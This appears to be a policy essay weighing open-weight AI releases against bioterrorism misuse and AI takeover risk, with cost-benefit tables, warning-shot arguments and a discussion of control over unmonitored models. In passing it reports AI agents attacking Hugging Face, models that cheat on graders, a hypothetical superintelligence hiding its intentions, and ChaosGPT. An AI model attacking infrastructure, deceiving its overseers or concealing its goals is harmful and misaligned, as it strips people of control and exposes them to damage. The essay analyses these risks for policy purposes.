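In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate OpenAI's July incident, tried to quantify the biological danger. Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, and compared publishing their weights with keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

Greenblatt guessed that open weights at this level would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1% a year, and put the expected deaths at about 100,000 a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives only 30,000, so reaching 100,000 requires either an added chance of about 0.33% or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there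 are. A commenter calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted to today's population, so 100,000 deaths would add about 4%.

Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that open release would add that much more to the economy than offering the same model as a service. If these were the only considerations, the weights should stay private.

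But Greenblatt was more worried about AI takeover, and put its probability at roughly 30%. Averaging over possible outcomes, Greenblatt expected takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce this risk by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought this benefit probably outweighed the deaths from misuse, but didn't say how large the reduction in risk would be.

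Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is 1.64 billion, so a year of open release that causes 100,000 deaths breaks even if it reduces the larger risk by one part in 16,400. The table below uses an invented reduction of one part in 10,000, then shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deaths from misuse | Expected deaths avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 100,000 | 164,000 | 64,000 fewer deaths |
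| AI would kill 2% of people in expectation, not 20% | 100,000 | 16,000 | 84,000 more deaths |
| Better access to closed models halves the research benefit | 100,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 more deaths |
| Filtered training data halves the deaths from misuse | 50,000 | 164,000 | 114,000 fewer deaths |
| A stronger model causes five times as many deaths | 500,000 | 164,000 | 336,000 more deaths |

Nobody has shown that open release reduces the risk of takeover at all, let alone by the required one part in 16,400, small as that is. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt considered probably bad. If that effect outweighed any safety benefit, publishing would increase expected deaths from takeover as well as from other causes. On Greenblatt's own figures, someone who thinks takeover unlikely should oppose publishing these models, even though people with that view often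 favour openness.

Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for releasing such models, and thought a company that released one would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. But Greenblatt also thought people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against release, because the fight would hurt them politically and the release was probably good on balance by their own standards. They could still press companies to keep their safety commitments and filter virology out of the training data. Greenblatt also wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders much more strictly, and thought this could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

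The case for withholding weights gets stronger as models become more capable. Greenblatt expected open release to be harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, mentions two relevant results that companies have reported since then: Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, designed a chip to run a very small model. Neither result measures how much faster algorithms are improving, so they don't show whether an open-weight model has reached Greenblatt's threshold.

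### Waiting for the first small disaster

Some people who fear takeover see a safety benefit in misuse itself. One forum contributor argued in the summer of 2026 that if strong models are continually released, criminals will try the worst prompts on each of them, and the world will learn what the models can do while the damage is still limited. Closed laboratories avoid such tests, so a model's capacity for harm can grow unnoticed until something like the July incident reveals it. The contributor wanted security researchers to find out which data centres current open-weight models could break into, so that the data centres' owners could fix the weaknesses before the next release.

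This works only if people recognise the warning, and the public might notice more break-ins without learning that a particular model caused them. The contributor also conceded that open models may be too far behind closed ones to give useful warning.

Alexander uses a similar idea to argue against campaigning for restrictions now. The public resists even small sacrifices before a disaster, Alexander writes, and demands drastic action after the first shock. Safety advocates should therefore use their political influence only where waiting for that shock would be too late. Takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open-weight models, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed, so hacking doesn't meet the condition.

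Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attackers are incompetent, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. Alexander argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and Alexander expects governments to panic and ban open weights in response. Campaigning for a ban before then would use up all the movement's goodwill and fail anyway, because the coalition for open weights is large and convinced that it is right. Alexander also thinks the coalition has a point about freedom and deserves the chance to show that defenders can cope.

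Alexander concedes one strong objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes bioterrorism twice as deadly and the time it makes it a thousand times as deadly. If attempts are independent and average one a year, and the interval lasts six months, there is a 61% chance of no attempt, and so no warning. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At four attempts a year, the chance of no warning falls to 14%, which is still high for a catastrophe. Alexander also answers that hacking alone will be enough to alarm people.

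Greenblatt and Alexander agree that a campaign isn't worthwhile, but they differ on how severe the first disaster might be. Greenblatt attributes most of the expected deaths to a small chance of a pandemic, so the first serious incident could kill millions. Alexander's reasoning depends on a mild incident coming first.

It also relies partly on closed models staying about six months ahead. Alexander argues that if the closed models are safe and the open ones dangerous, developers can use those months to warn everyone and prepare, and will still have better AI to defend with afterwards. Six months is within the range of current estimates, though the gap can be much shorter just after a strong open release. Even a six-month lead is useful only if the developers share what they find and can trust their own models. Alexander says nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the second condition is not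 met today.

A ban after the first disaster could stop only future releases. Models already published would stay in circulation, and people could go on improving them.

### A model with nobody in charge

Most research on keeping AI under control assumes that whoever runs the model wants to control it. An essay from early 2025 argued that this assumption fails for models with open weights, and that nobody had a plan for that case. Someone who downloads a model may leave out monitoring because it costs money, or may deliberately tell the model to cause harm. In April 2023 an anonymous developer instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity", though it achieved nothing.

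The essay's author had asked several researchers about this in 2024. Most considered loss of control mainly a problem for the leading laboratories, whose models would become dangerous first and give the world time to react. The author listed four reasons for doubt:

- A laboratory that found a serious problem might keep it secret.
- Researchers didn't agree on what evidence would count as serious.
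- Other developers might go on publishing weights after a warning.
- Governments had made no commitment to stop them.

OpenAI published a detailed account of its July 2026 incident, which counts against the first of these doubts. The third looks well founded, because Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon all released weights afterwards. According to NVIDIA's announcement, SpaceXAI also plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

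The author didn't recommend a ban. Governments around the world would need severe penalties and intrusive surveillance to stop people from using models already in circulation, and decades of laws against film piracy have not stopped copying. Rules limited to a few countries would send developers elsewhere. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei's preferred chokepoint is the supply of chips, which developers need before they have any weights to publish.

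In the essay's comments, a researcher who works on controlling AI argued that the world is better off if the most powerful developers have safe models, even when others run unsafe ones, because the safe models can defend against the unsafe ones and compete with them for resources. Another commenter argued that weights alone don't give a small group much power, since running many copies takes a lot of computing power. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they relied on both their numbers and computing power. But a third commenter objected that a model needs very little computing power to give instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors.

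Limited computing power reduces some dangers much more than others. A downloaded model that probes its owner's network from one rented server can do less than hundreds of agents in a large data centre. But OpenAI could shut its agents down and lock away the weights, whereas stopping a private copy depends entirely on its owner, who may not be watching and may not want to stop it.

### Competitive pressure to shorten the checks

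On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published the second open letter of the month, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, because they fear that intense competition will push it ahead too fast.

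Open weights could add to this pressure. A laboratory with a secure lead has time to check its graders. If a free model will match its product within months, each week of checking costs more in lost sales. In the 2022 email, Altman wanted OpenAI to publish its small model soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, a competitor, released open models, so the prospect of a rival's open release was already a reason for OpenAI to hurry its own.

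The industry letter's signatories count the same competition as a benefit because it lowers prices and spreads the gains. They may be right about prices but wrong about safety. The leading closed companies also compete with each other, though, and would continue to if nobody published weights. No one appears to have measured how much time, if any, open releases have taken away from safety checks. Requiring the same minimum checks from every developer would address the pressure to rush more directly than a rule about publication, because no company would fall behind by doing checks that its competitors skip.

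### Closed laboratories also hurry

Keeping weights closed doesn't prevent a rushed run. OpenAI and Anthropic both let graders see reasoning that should have been hidden, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a closed laboratory. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but the company publicly named its models only on 21 July, about ten days after the attack began.

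Developers of both closed and open-weight models can stop a release that goes wrong in testing. According to Huxiu, Altman told POLITICO that OpenAI had halted GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed an internal alignment evaluation. The advantage of a closed release is that the developer can still withdraw or repair the model afterwards if testing missed a fault.

Being able to fix a closed model after release could even encourage haste. A developer that expects to correct mistakes later has less reason to look for them beforehand, while one that is about to publish weights has only one chance. This is a guess about incentives, and companies may not behave this way. Developers of open-weight models have documented fewer safety tests than the leading closed developers, perhaps because most of the harm a downloaded model causes falls on other people.

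Outsiders also see less of a closed model, and they often don't learn why a company delayed a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees safety at the company. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and that its requests for information had caused further delays. The committee met no resistance. This is good evidence that somebody inside the company can delay a release, but the public doesn't know when the committee did so or what was wrong with the models.

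Publishing the weights wouldn't have answered those questions either. Someone who downloads a model may find that it cheats, but can't tell from the weights how carefully its developer trained it.
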